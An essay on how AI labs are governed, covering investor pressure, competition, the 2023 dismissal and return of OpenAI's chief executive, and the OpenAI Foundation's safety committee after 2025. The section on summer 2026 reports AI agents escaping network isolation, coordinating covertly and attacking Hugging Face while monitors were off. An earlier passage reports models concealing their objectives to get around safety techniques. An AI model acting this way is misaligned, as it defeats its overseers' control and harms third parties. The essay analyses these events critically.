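Venture capital firms usually fund a start-up in rounds, and its bargaining position weakens as it spends the money it has. It can look for new investors, but they will wonder why the existing ones refused to continue. Weiss points out that an investor could use this leverage to demand that the start-up release an unsafe product early. A supplier of computing power can do the same, and so can a founder whose departure would leave the investors with a company of little value.

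He gives an example in which even a perfectly public-spirited director gives in. A start-up's product has a value to society of V, after subtracting the expected harm. A safety feature would add 10 to that value but make the product somewhat less profitable. The investor threatens to withhold all funding unless the company releases the product immediately without the feature. Losing the funding would close the company, and society would get 0.

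| V, without the feature | What the director does if nobody threatens | What the director does under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | Releases nothing (0) | Releases nothing (0) | 0 |
| −5 | Adds the feature and releases (5) | Lets the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | Adds the feature and releases (15) | Releases without the feature (5) | 10 |

In the last row the director is right to give in, because a product worth 5 is better than none. Only directors who would minimize risk regardless of the benefits lost could ignore this kind of pressure completely, and Weiss thinks they would harm society too, by blocking products that do more good than harm.

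The example depends on the threat being believable. The safety feature costs the investor a little profit, but if the company closes, the investor loses its whole investment. A director who understood this could refuse and expect the investor to back down, unless the investor could easily move its money to a competitor. The example also assumes the director knows V. If the true value could be anywhere from −15 to 5, the investor will argue for 5, and a director who wants the company to survive has a motive to believe it. Poor understanding of the risk therefore makes it easier for directors to give in without feeling guilty.

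Large companies still invest in AI labs in stages. According to *Anthropic's S-1*, an account of the company's finances by the investment platform Augment, Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, and some of the payments depend on milestones. Tying payments to a revenue target would discourage caution, but tying them to a technical target might not.

Cash is the best defense. Anthropic has enough in reserve to survive the loss of almost any single investor, but OpenAI still spends far more than it earns, so it will need investors' goodwill again fairly soon. A lab can also buy computing power from several suppliers, so that no single one can stop its work. But this requires signing more contracts, and if those are hard to cancel, the lab needs steady revenue to pay for them.

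### Rivals that do not wait

Competition can encourage good behavior, as it does in a market that Hart and Zingales describe. Suppose a factory can make 10 units at a cost of 5 each by polluting, or 8 each without polluting. At a market price of 12, it earns 70 by polluting and 40 by staying clean, so clean production costs the shareholders 30. If competition pushes the price down to 7, the factory earns only 20 by polluting and would lose 10 by producing cleanly. The clean choice is then to close and earn nothing, which costs the shareholders 20. Because avoiding pollution now costs them less, more shareholders should be willing to choose it.

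But the "clean" choice now means closing the company. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that managers and workers may care more about the company's survival than about anything else, and may persuade the shareholders to accept the pollution. That seems likely at a lab whose staff believe they are building the most important technology of the century.

A single careless rival creates a harder problem. Suppose two labs each serve half the market. If the careful lab served everyone, the chance of a disaster in a given year would be 1 percent. If the other lab did, it would be 3 percent. With the market split, the chance is about 2 percent. If the careful lab withdraws and its rival takes over its customers, the chance rises to 3 percent. If the careful lab instead drops some precautions to keep its customers, so that its risk if it served everyone would be 2 percent, the combined chance is 2.5 percent.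 Dropping precautions therefore looks safer than withdrawing, but a law that held both labs to the careful lab's original standard would reduce the chance to 1 percent.

This reasoning depends on the assumption that risk grows with use. That is plausible for bad medical advice, but other dangers depend more on how many labs build very capable models, since any of them might lose control of a model or let someone steal it. In that case, the two labs' risks add up to about 4 percent, and the careful lab would reduce the total to 3 percent by leaving. A lab that justifies its speed by pointing to worse competitors should therefore say which kind of harm it means. It also has to be right that it is the careful one, which every lab is inclined to believe about itself. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is morally acceptable to do something bad because others would do it anyway, but they leave the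 question open.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, expect little benefit to society if only one or two labs have guardians, meaning people outside the investors' control who can put the mission before profit. They write that "unguarded" companies will rush to take the profitable opportunities that "guarded" ones give up. This argument is convincing when several labs are about equally advanced. But a lab with a six-month lead could spend three months on extra tests and still release first. It can use its lead this way only if it doesn't feel obliged to extend it.

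A stock market listing may make commercial pressure harder to resist. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes what could happen if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first. Analysts might conclude that Anthropic was slow and too cautious, even if it had made the right decision, and its executives would have to defend themselves to impatient investors every quarter.

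Rules that applied to every lab would remove most of the disadvantage of being careful, because no competitor could gain by ignoring them. Anthropic's position appears to follow this logic. Mowshowitz interprets its share-sale filing to mean that the company is willing to admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access similar to an employee's) whatever its rivals do. He thinks it would accept the other proposals for slowing development only if they applied to the whole industry.

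### A mission that few people can enforce

Commitments that cost money last longer if someone can sue to enforce them, but the people a lab might harm usually can't. In a nonprofit, typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of duty. Weiss cites the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who say attorneys general have limited resources and act infrequently. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty.

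Anthropic's trust has an enforcement rule that may even discourage caution. Its legal advisers have said that the company can sue the trustees, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* observes that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but presumably not trustees who let it take profitable risks. Trustees who worry about lawsuits would thus have a reason to be lenient.

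Even a willing plaintiff would struggle to prove that a company had betrayed its mission. Hart and Zingales thought founders could write their goals into the charter and let courts hold directors to them, but were skeptical that this would work. Courts already find it hard to catch directors who fail to pursue profit, even though profit can be measured. For the same reason, Hart and Zingales wondered whether benefit corporations would succeed.

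OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. One director could sincerely cite this as a reason to hold back a dangerous model, and another as a reason to release it, since the revenue would pay for safety research and keep a less careful company from taking the lead. A company can therefore change its behavior a great deal without rewording its mission or knowingly violating it. Fried and Reiter add that a company can't design a bonus for serving such an open-ended goal, so the guardians have no financial reason to pursue it well. They conclude that guardians may do too much as well as too little.

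A precise promise would be easier to enforce, such as a charter that forbids the release of any model until an outside tester has studied it for sixty days. But founders can't foresee every situation, and Hart and Zingales suspect that courts might not uphold a charter "set in stone" if enough later shareholders wanted to change it. Choosing a better enforcer may be more practical. The enforcer of a purpose trust, for example, doesn't need to own shares in the company.

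### Rewarding what people can measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs made up of several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. A school, for example, can measure its pupils' test scores much more easily than their curiosity. If it pays teachers a bonus for higher scores, they will spend more time on test practice and less on everything else. A larger bonus makes this neglect worse. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when people would do a reasonable job for a flat salary, an employer may do best to offer no bonus, even for a task it can measure perfectly.

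Executives at an AI lab can check revenue, users and test scores at any time, but they have no record of the accidents that didn't happen. If a safety team halves the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, the chance of getting through ten years without one rises from 82 percent to 90 percent. After a decade with no accident, the chief executive would still have almost no evidence about whether the team had achieved anything. But if the lab had delayed a major release by three months at the team's request, the cost would have appeared in the next quarterly results.

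A company facing a familiar risk can get around this by measuring precautions instead of accidents. An airline can count completed inspections because decades of crash investigations have established which inspections matter. AI labs have no comparable record. Nobody knows how much a given test or safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so a manager learns little from counting safeguards. Poor understanding of a risk therefore makes the imbalance worse, because the company can measure neither the results of its safety work nor the quality of the effort.

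A lab can adopt a substitute measure of safety, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses, but staff will then improve that number whether or not the danger falls. The substitutes may also become less reliable, a problem that the lab doesn't have when it measures revenue. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior. Anthropic added that this may reduce its ability to measure alignment, meaning how closely the models' behavior matches what their developers intend. Its models also do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and the company warned that misaligned behavior could undermine that work.

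Securities law adds to the imbalance, because it makes a listed company investigate and report what could hurt its investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus to cover them. Word count is a crude guide to a company's priorities, and Anthropic did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Still, a company builds its reporting systems around what it has to report every quarter.

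Holmström and Milgrom's work suggests a partial remedy of assigning measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A lab does this when it has a separate safety team whose members earn nothing extra for an early release. Share ownership partly undoes this separation because it ties both the safety team's and the sales team's wealth to the share price. An executive also eventually has to weigh the two teams' advice, when the sales team has good figures and the safety team has mostly judgment to offer.

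### How profit can support safety

A company that wants to make money also has reasons to be careful. Business customers prefer a model that follows instructions and doesn't leak their data, and some of the techniques that make a model controllable also make it more useful. A bad reputation also costs money. If a scandal would cut Anthropic's $1.5 trillion listing value by a tenth, removing a 1 percent chance of that scandal is worth $1.5 billion to shareholders. Weiss argues that directors of ordinary companies can already spend money on such precautions, as long as they can plausibly present the spending as good for the company's long-term value.

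Weiss also doubts that people without a financial interest always make safer decisions. Some accidents happen because the people in charge don't understand the technology, and founders usually understand it better than any outside director. This is a serious point about technical faults, especially early in a product's development. It is weaker for questions such as how much risk the public should bear, because technical knowledge doesn't settle whose interests should come first.

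Profit also pays for research. SAN reports that Anthropic spends almost all of its revenue on research and development, while Google spends up to 15 percent. A lab that investors and engineers avoided because of its unusual structure would have less to spend, which Weiss considers a loss to society. But research and development includes building more capable models as well as making them safe, so total spending is a poor measure of how much the revenue improves safety.

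Some customers see a lab's restrictions as a defect in its product. Nolan recounts that Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded in February 2026 by announcing a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government. Anthropic has told investors that its continuing dispute with the Pentagon could lead other customers to delay buying or not buy at all.

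Liability works best for moderate harms. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents will charge a careless company more, or require precautions before covering it. Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the damage exceeds what insurers can cover, the company's owners can lose no more than the value of the company.

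Society should be willing to spend up to $160 billion to remove a 1 percent chance of a pandemic as costly as Covid-19 was to the United States, at about $16 trillion. Anthropic's owners, who could lose $1.5 trillion at most, should be willing to spend up to $15 billion. That would still pay for a great deal of safety work, but the owners would have to believe the 1 percent estimate. An executive who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 would spend at most $150 million, and nobody has the data to prove that executive wrong.

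## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving. Those five days are unusually well documented because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the 2026 trial made many private messages public and put most of the main participants under oath. The judge accepted a jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

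### The 2019 structure

In March 2019 OpenAI moved most of its staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and talent. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds. Any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

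The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first duty was to OpenAI's charter, a statement of its mission. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees all signed agreements accepting that the charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake. A later operating agreement, quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". It added that it would be hard to know what role money would play after the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work.

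Microsoft did not see its $1 billion investment in 2019 as a donation. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was not sure it was "terribly constraining". She expected Microsoft to earn far more by selling cloud computing, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit.

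Later terms made the cap even harder to reach, so it can hardly have restrained anyone in 2023. Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that under a 2023 agreement Microsoft could expect $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. OpenAI would have had to make $275 billion to pay everyone's target returns before the nonprofit received what was left. From 2025, investors' targets were to grow by 20 percent a year, doubling in less than four years.

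Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran OpenAI, but it could veto a merger, a dissolution or a change of structure. These required the consent of limited partners who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent.

### Five days in November

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The three outsiders needed Sutskever's vote for a majority. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and at the board's request he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent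 pattern of lying".

On Thursday night the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would take over as interim chief executive the next day. Around noon on Friday they told Altman he was dismissed. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered the board's work, but gave no examples. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He quit the company that night, and so did the head of research.

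By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman's team. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new research group, and promised to keep working with OpenAI under Shear (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023). Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole team would cost about $25 billion, or more than $32 million per employee, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives the offer as up to $29 billion.

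By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97 percent) had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Another published count gives almost the same share. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports that the signatories complained the board had "never provided any written evidence" for its allegations.

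In their letter, the employees also wrote that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission" (quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*). They cited this as a sign that the directors were unfit. Yet the remark is close to what OpenAI had required its employees to accept in writing since 2019. Sutskever also signed the letter, and he later testified that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Fortune (2026) reports.

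Employees also had money at stake. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* reported that a sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was in its final stages when the board acted. Some investors considered writing the shares down to zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The sale was back on track after Altman returned, and buyers were expected to take up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more, according to *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

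The remaining directors looked for another solution and met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The idea was consistent with OpenAI's 2019 declaration that it would merge with a like-minded organization to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing. But Microsoft could probably have vetoed the merger, which would not have stopped the staff from leaving anyway.

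On Tuesday Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed candidates for a new board by text message. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He later testified that he objected because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, GeekWire reported during the trial. Altman then proposed Bret Taylor, a technology executive, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, who would be the only one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman to keep his seat, and asked, "Can you guys live with it?" That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive, at first without a seat on the board.

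### Legal power and practical power

The board had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman and did so without asking anyone's permission. But it had no comparable right over the resources OpenAI depended on. Employees could resign, new investors could refuse to buy shares, and the company did its computing on Microsoft's servers.

An employee who quit OpenAI on her own would have given up shares she had not yet earned and might have ended up far from her colleagues. With Microsoft's job offer, the whole team could move together and expect Microsoft to make up for the lost shares. According to Luciano-Adams, Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus" because it made the threat to leave much more believable and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

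It also changed which choice best served the mission. The directors could have hoped that the work would slow down if the staff scattered, but if everyone went to Microsoft, the same people would build the same systems in a company with no nonprofit overseeing it. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have given in, much like the public-spirited director in Weiss's example.

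Nadella denied demanding Altman's return. He testified that he was trying to stop employees from going to competitors, that Altman had started the discussion about directors, and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones. All this is probably accurate, but nearly the entire staff had an offer from Microsoft, so appointing a board that Microsoft firmly opposed would have been hard. Nadella had suggested nobody with a safety background and, when asked why, said he did not think safety was the problem. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

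The employees and Microsoft were both superstakeholders, but the fact that 97 percent of employees signed the letter doesn't show how much the share sale mattered to them. They could have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the board's silence, and some may have signed because all their colleagues had.

### Why the directors acted

The best-supported explanation for the dismissal is a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale reached this conclusion and found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances.

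The review was not fully independent. Taylor and Summers oversaw it (OpenAI, 2023), and both had joined the board under the settlement that restored Altman. The company never released the full report. Still, some of its findings were awkward for Altman. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion and that its public statement had accurately given its reasons. They also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which is much weaker than finding that he had been candid.

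At the trial, two of the directors explained what they had meant. Toner described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and had heard similar concerns from senior executives. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports. Toner and McCauley had also learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from social media.

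Altman replied that ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", and said there had been misunderstandings (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The witnesses against him had their own interests. Sutskever, for example, runs a competing lab, though he also held about $7 billion in OpenAI shares when he testified and stood to lose money if he damaged the company. But several people who had worked closely with Altman gave similar accounts, which are hard to attribute to one person's grievance.

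Neither WilmerHale's summary nor this testimony supports the idea that the directors were trying to stop a particular dangerous model. But safety and trust are difficult to separate, because a part-time board usually learns from the chief executive whether a model has passed its safety review. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom they had hired, said that if the allegation was true, no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. McCauley testified that the board's doubts about its oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. The directors could therefore have acted over Altman's honesty while thinking mainly about future risks.

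Personal conflict probably played some part, but there is little evidence that it drove the decision. Sutskever accused Altman of setting executives against each other, and Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Nadella suspected "jealousies", but he was guessing, since by his own account the directors never gave him a clear reason.

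Poor preparation helps explain why the dismissal failed. WilmerHale found that the directors rushed, gave important partners no notice, and did not make a full inquiry or let Altman respond. They expected the change to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. They had Sutskever's 52 pages, yet the staff complained of seeing no written evidence. There may have been good reasons for secrecy. Executives who had complained in confidence could have suffered if Altman stayed, and a longer process would have given him more time to organize. But the directors could have prepared a few specific examples for the staff and for Microsoft, whose support they would need within hours.

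### The argument over self-governance

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that AI companies should not govern themselves. They had once thought OpenAI's structure might work, but now concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives and that governments needed to start building effective regulation. They mentioned Altman's return to the board that March and the departure of senior staff who had worked on safety as further bad signs.

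Taylor had already given the later board's view, accepting that the former directors had acted in good faith but describing the matter as "simply a breakdown in trust" (OODAloop, 2024). He and Summers replied to the article in the same magazine a few days later. They cited WilmerHale's finding that product safety had not been the reason for the dismissal, and wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact.

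They defend Altman better than they defend the structure. Even if they were right about him and the old board had misjudged him completely, OpenAI's founders had given that board the final say over who ran the company, and its decision lasted less than a week. This one case is enough to disprove the idea that legal control of a lab guarantees practical control.

The episode does not prove that the profit motive defeated OpenAI's board. The staff of a charity hospital might also revolt if its board dismissed a popular director without explanation. At OpenAI, financial pressure, loyalty to Altman and the board's own mistakes all worked against the board at once, so nobody can say whether a better-prepared board would have won. Some critics mainly blame the directors. The directors also did not try to halt a model. If they had delayed a single release and published test results to justify it,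 some of the 747 employees who threatened to leave might have taken their side, and Microsoft would have had less reason to offer everyone a job.

Events before the dismissal support Toner and McCauley's argument better than the five days after it do. According to Murati's notes from 2022, the goal people at OpenAI cited most often was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's executives wanted the company to reach that figure before they would justify investing up to $10 billion more, and OpenAI expanded its sales operation. In January 2023, Altman asked Nadella when he would like OpenAI to start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that sooner was best. Microsoft could influence these decisions through the chief executive without having to persuade the board.

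## What can OpenAI's nonprofit stop since 2025, and has it done so?

In 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit legally controlled the whole company, but its dismissal of the chief executive didn't last. About a year later, OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control, then dropped the proposal after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Since October 2025 the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, has had fewer powers, the most important of which is to stop the release of a model. The chair of its safety committee has testified that the committee twice formally asked for a delay, but the public doesn't know which models it wanted delayed or why.

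### What investors wanted and what the states required

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that its board was considering a structure in which a public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that the existing structure didn't let its board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission.

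Those people stood to gain a good deal from a restructuring. The old terms capped their returns and would have given them nothing from AGI, and Fortune (2024) reported that both limits were likely to change under a more conventional structure. Some investors also made their funding conditional on it. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed in March 2025 to lead a $40 billion investment, but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

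The attorneys general of Delaware and California also had leverage, because they could go to court. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, and California's supervises charities that hold assets there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what Attorney General Kathy Jennings sought in a review that lasted over a year: the safety mission had to come before the company's financial interests, the nonprofit had to keep control, and it had to get a fair deal in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, who chairs both the nonprofit and the company, acknowledged that the plan had changed in discussions with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer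 (2025).

In October both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the work of a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, compares the result with what came before:

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Over the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and can block releases |
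| Mission or profit | Mission first | At best, directors balance the two | Mission only on safety and security, a balance elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion (9 to 19 percent) | 26 percent (about $130 billion), plus a warrant |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Over everything the nonprofit controlled | Almost none | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 commitments |

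Investors got most of what they wanted. The caps on their returns are gone, and the nonprofit no longer has a special right to govern AGI. Microsoft received 27 percent of the company, slightly more than the nonprofit, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Whether the nonprofit made a good trade depends on how likely returns were to exceed the old caps, and OpenAI has not published the caps' full terms.

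The stake also gives the nonprofit a reason to want growth. Its warrant brings it extra shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would value the company at roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias decisions about releasing models. The nonprofit's ordinary shares create the same problem on a larger scale. By September 2026 they were worth close to $200 billion, so a 10 percent rise in the share price would add about $20 billion, some twenty times the minimum the Foundation planned to spend in a year. The directors can't keep that money, but a conscientious director might find the good it could do harder to ignore than a personal bonus.

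### The Foundation's powers

The Foundation controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC, through Class N shares. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), these shares carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them.

Other shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow the October 2025 shareholdings, the Foundation has 26 percent, so removing a director against its wishes would take about 90 percent of the remaining votes (66.7 ÷ 74), which would be impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. The rule still gives investors a way to punish a director who puts the mission first too often.

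The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or the governance guidelines, sell itself or its material assets, create most new kinds of shares that could vote on directors, or weaken the Class N rights. These vetoes prevent anyone except the Foundation's own board, which may give up its Class N shares, from dismantling the structure. The vetoes don't cover budgets, prices, lobbying or most partnerships.

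Safety and security decisions follow a different rule. Before the deal closed, OpenAI promised that the mission would always guide these decisions, which would have left room for other considerations. The final charter is stricter and requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A director who delays a model on safety grounds therefore doesn't have to show that she balanced investors' interests against the public's, as a director of an ordinary PBC would.

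OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as safety and security. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon clearly counts, but a launch date or a sales target may not, even though either can determine how long testers have to work. Directors can also end up considering revenue in a safety decision if they sincerely believe the mission depends on it.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees safety practices in the development and deployment of models. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The agreements give the committee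 no equally explicit power to halt a training run or the use of a model inside OpenAI, although it might be able to require such a halt as a safeguard.

Unlike most companies' social commitments, these are enforceable. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the state's consent. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also step in if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, but they would first have to find out that it had done so.

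### How OpenAI decides on a release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the division of roles, which works roughly as follows.

1. OpenAI tests the model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research.
2. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has crossed a risk threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and makes a recommendation.
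3. The chief executive, or someone designated in his place, decides.
4. The SSC can intervene and require more safeguards or stop the release.

It is unclear whether the last step is a required approval or only a chance to object. California's memorandum calls for a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right", which suggests that a model can't be released until the committee agrees. But a power to intervene after the chief executive has decided suggests that the release goes ahead unless the committee stops it. As with the *Challenger* launch, the difference matters most when the evidence is thin, because a committee that isn't sure would block the model if its approval were required but let it through if it could only object. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority.

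OpenAI last updated the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so it does not reflect the new corporate structure or the SSC's power to halt a release that meets the thresholds. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026) objects that it is weaker than the first. The Preparedness Framework also applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer document mostly covers external releases and makes consulting outside experts optional. But the newer document is the one OpenAI can be penalized for breaking under California law.

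### The delays Kolter described

The best public evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Many other times, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, and the extra work had delayed the release. He said nobody had pushed back.

Kolter was under oath, but he had some interest in describing the oversight as effective, given what Musk accused OpenAI of. The length of the delays is not public, and it is unclear whether they came before or after the restructuring. The company may have accepted them without resistance because it respects the committee or because the requests were easy to grant. A two-week delay to finish a test is much easier to accept than a six-month delay that lets a competitor take the lead, and there is no public case of the longer kind.

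### The summer of 2026

In the summer of the Foundation's first year, AI agents evaded OpenAI's network restrictions during training and cybersecurity tests, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was the worst safety failure of that year, and it did not involve a release. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's own reports and other accounts.

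By May 12, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other were communicating through an improvised message board. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. In the attack that followed, about 700 agents carried out over 17,000 actions in a weekend, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were responsible, and only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The automated monitors that read the models' reasoning had not been running on these evaluations.

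The key decisions, such as letting the evaluation continue on June 27 and resuming work on July 7, concerned models that OpenAI was still testing, so a veto over release would have come too late. The charter clause offered little help either, because it binds directors, and there is no sign that directors made these choices. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. The committee was unlikely to understand evidence that OpenAI's engineers misread, but someone with no stake in the schedule might have asked on June 27 why the evaluation had to continue.

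OpenAI reported in August that, in response, it was slowing the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs, had taken a two-week pause, and was applying monitoring and other safeguards earlier in training. It also gave the SSC oversight of the investigation. Around the same time, it preliminarily found that its next model, Astra, might have reached a "critical" level of ability in cyber operations. The Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for that level because OpenAI had planned to write them later, before any model reached it. OpenAI therefore had to work them out while Astra was in development. It restarted its largest training run on August 28.

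A month later OpenAI held back the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. This shows that OpenAI's staff can get a major release postponed, at least when they and the management agree, but not that the SSC overruled anyone. The delay also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the whole industry was under pressure over safety and OpenAI had more to lose than usual from a careless release.

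### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven board members are also directors of the company. They may have to consider only humanity's interests when judging a model, but also the shareholders' interests when judging a contract. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on these duties, and the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers provide it.

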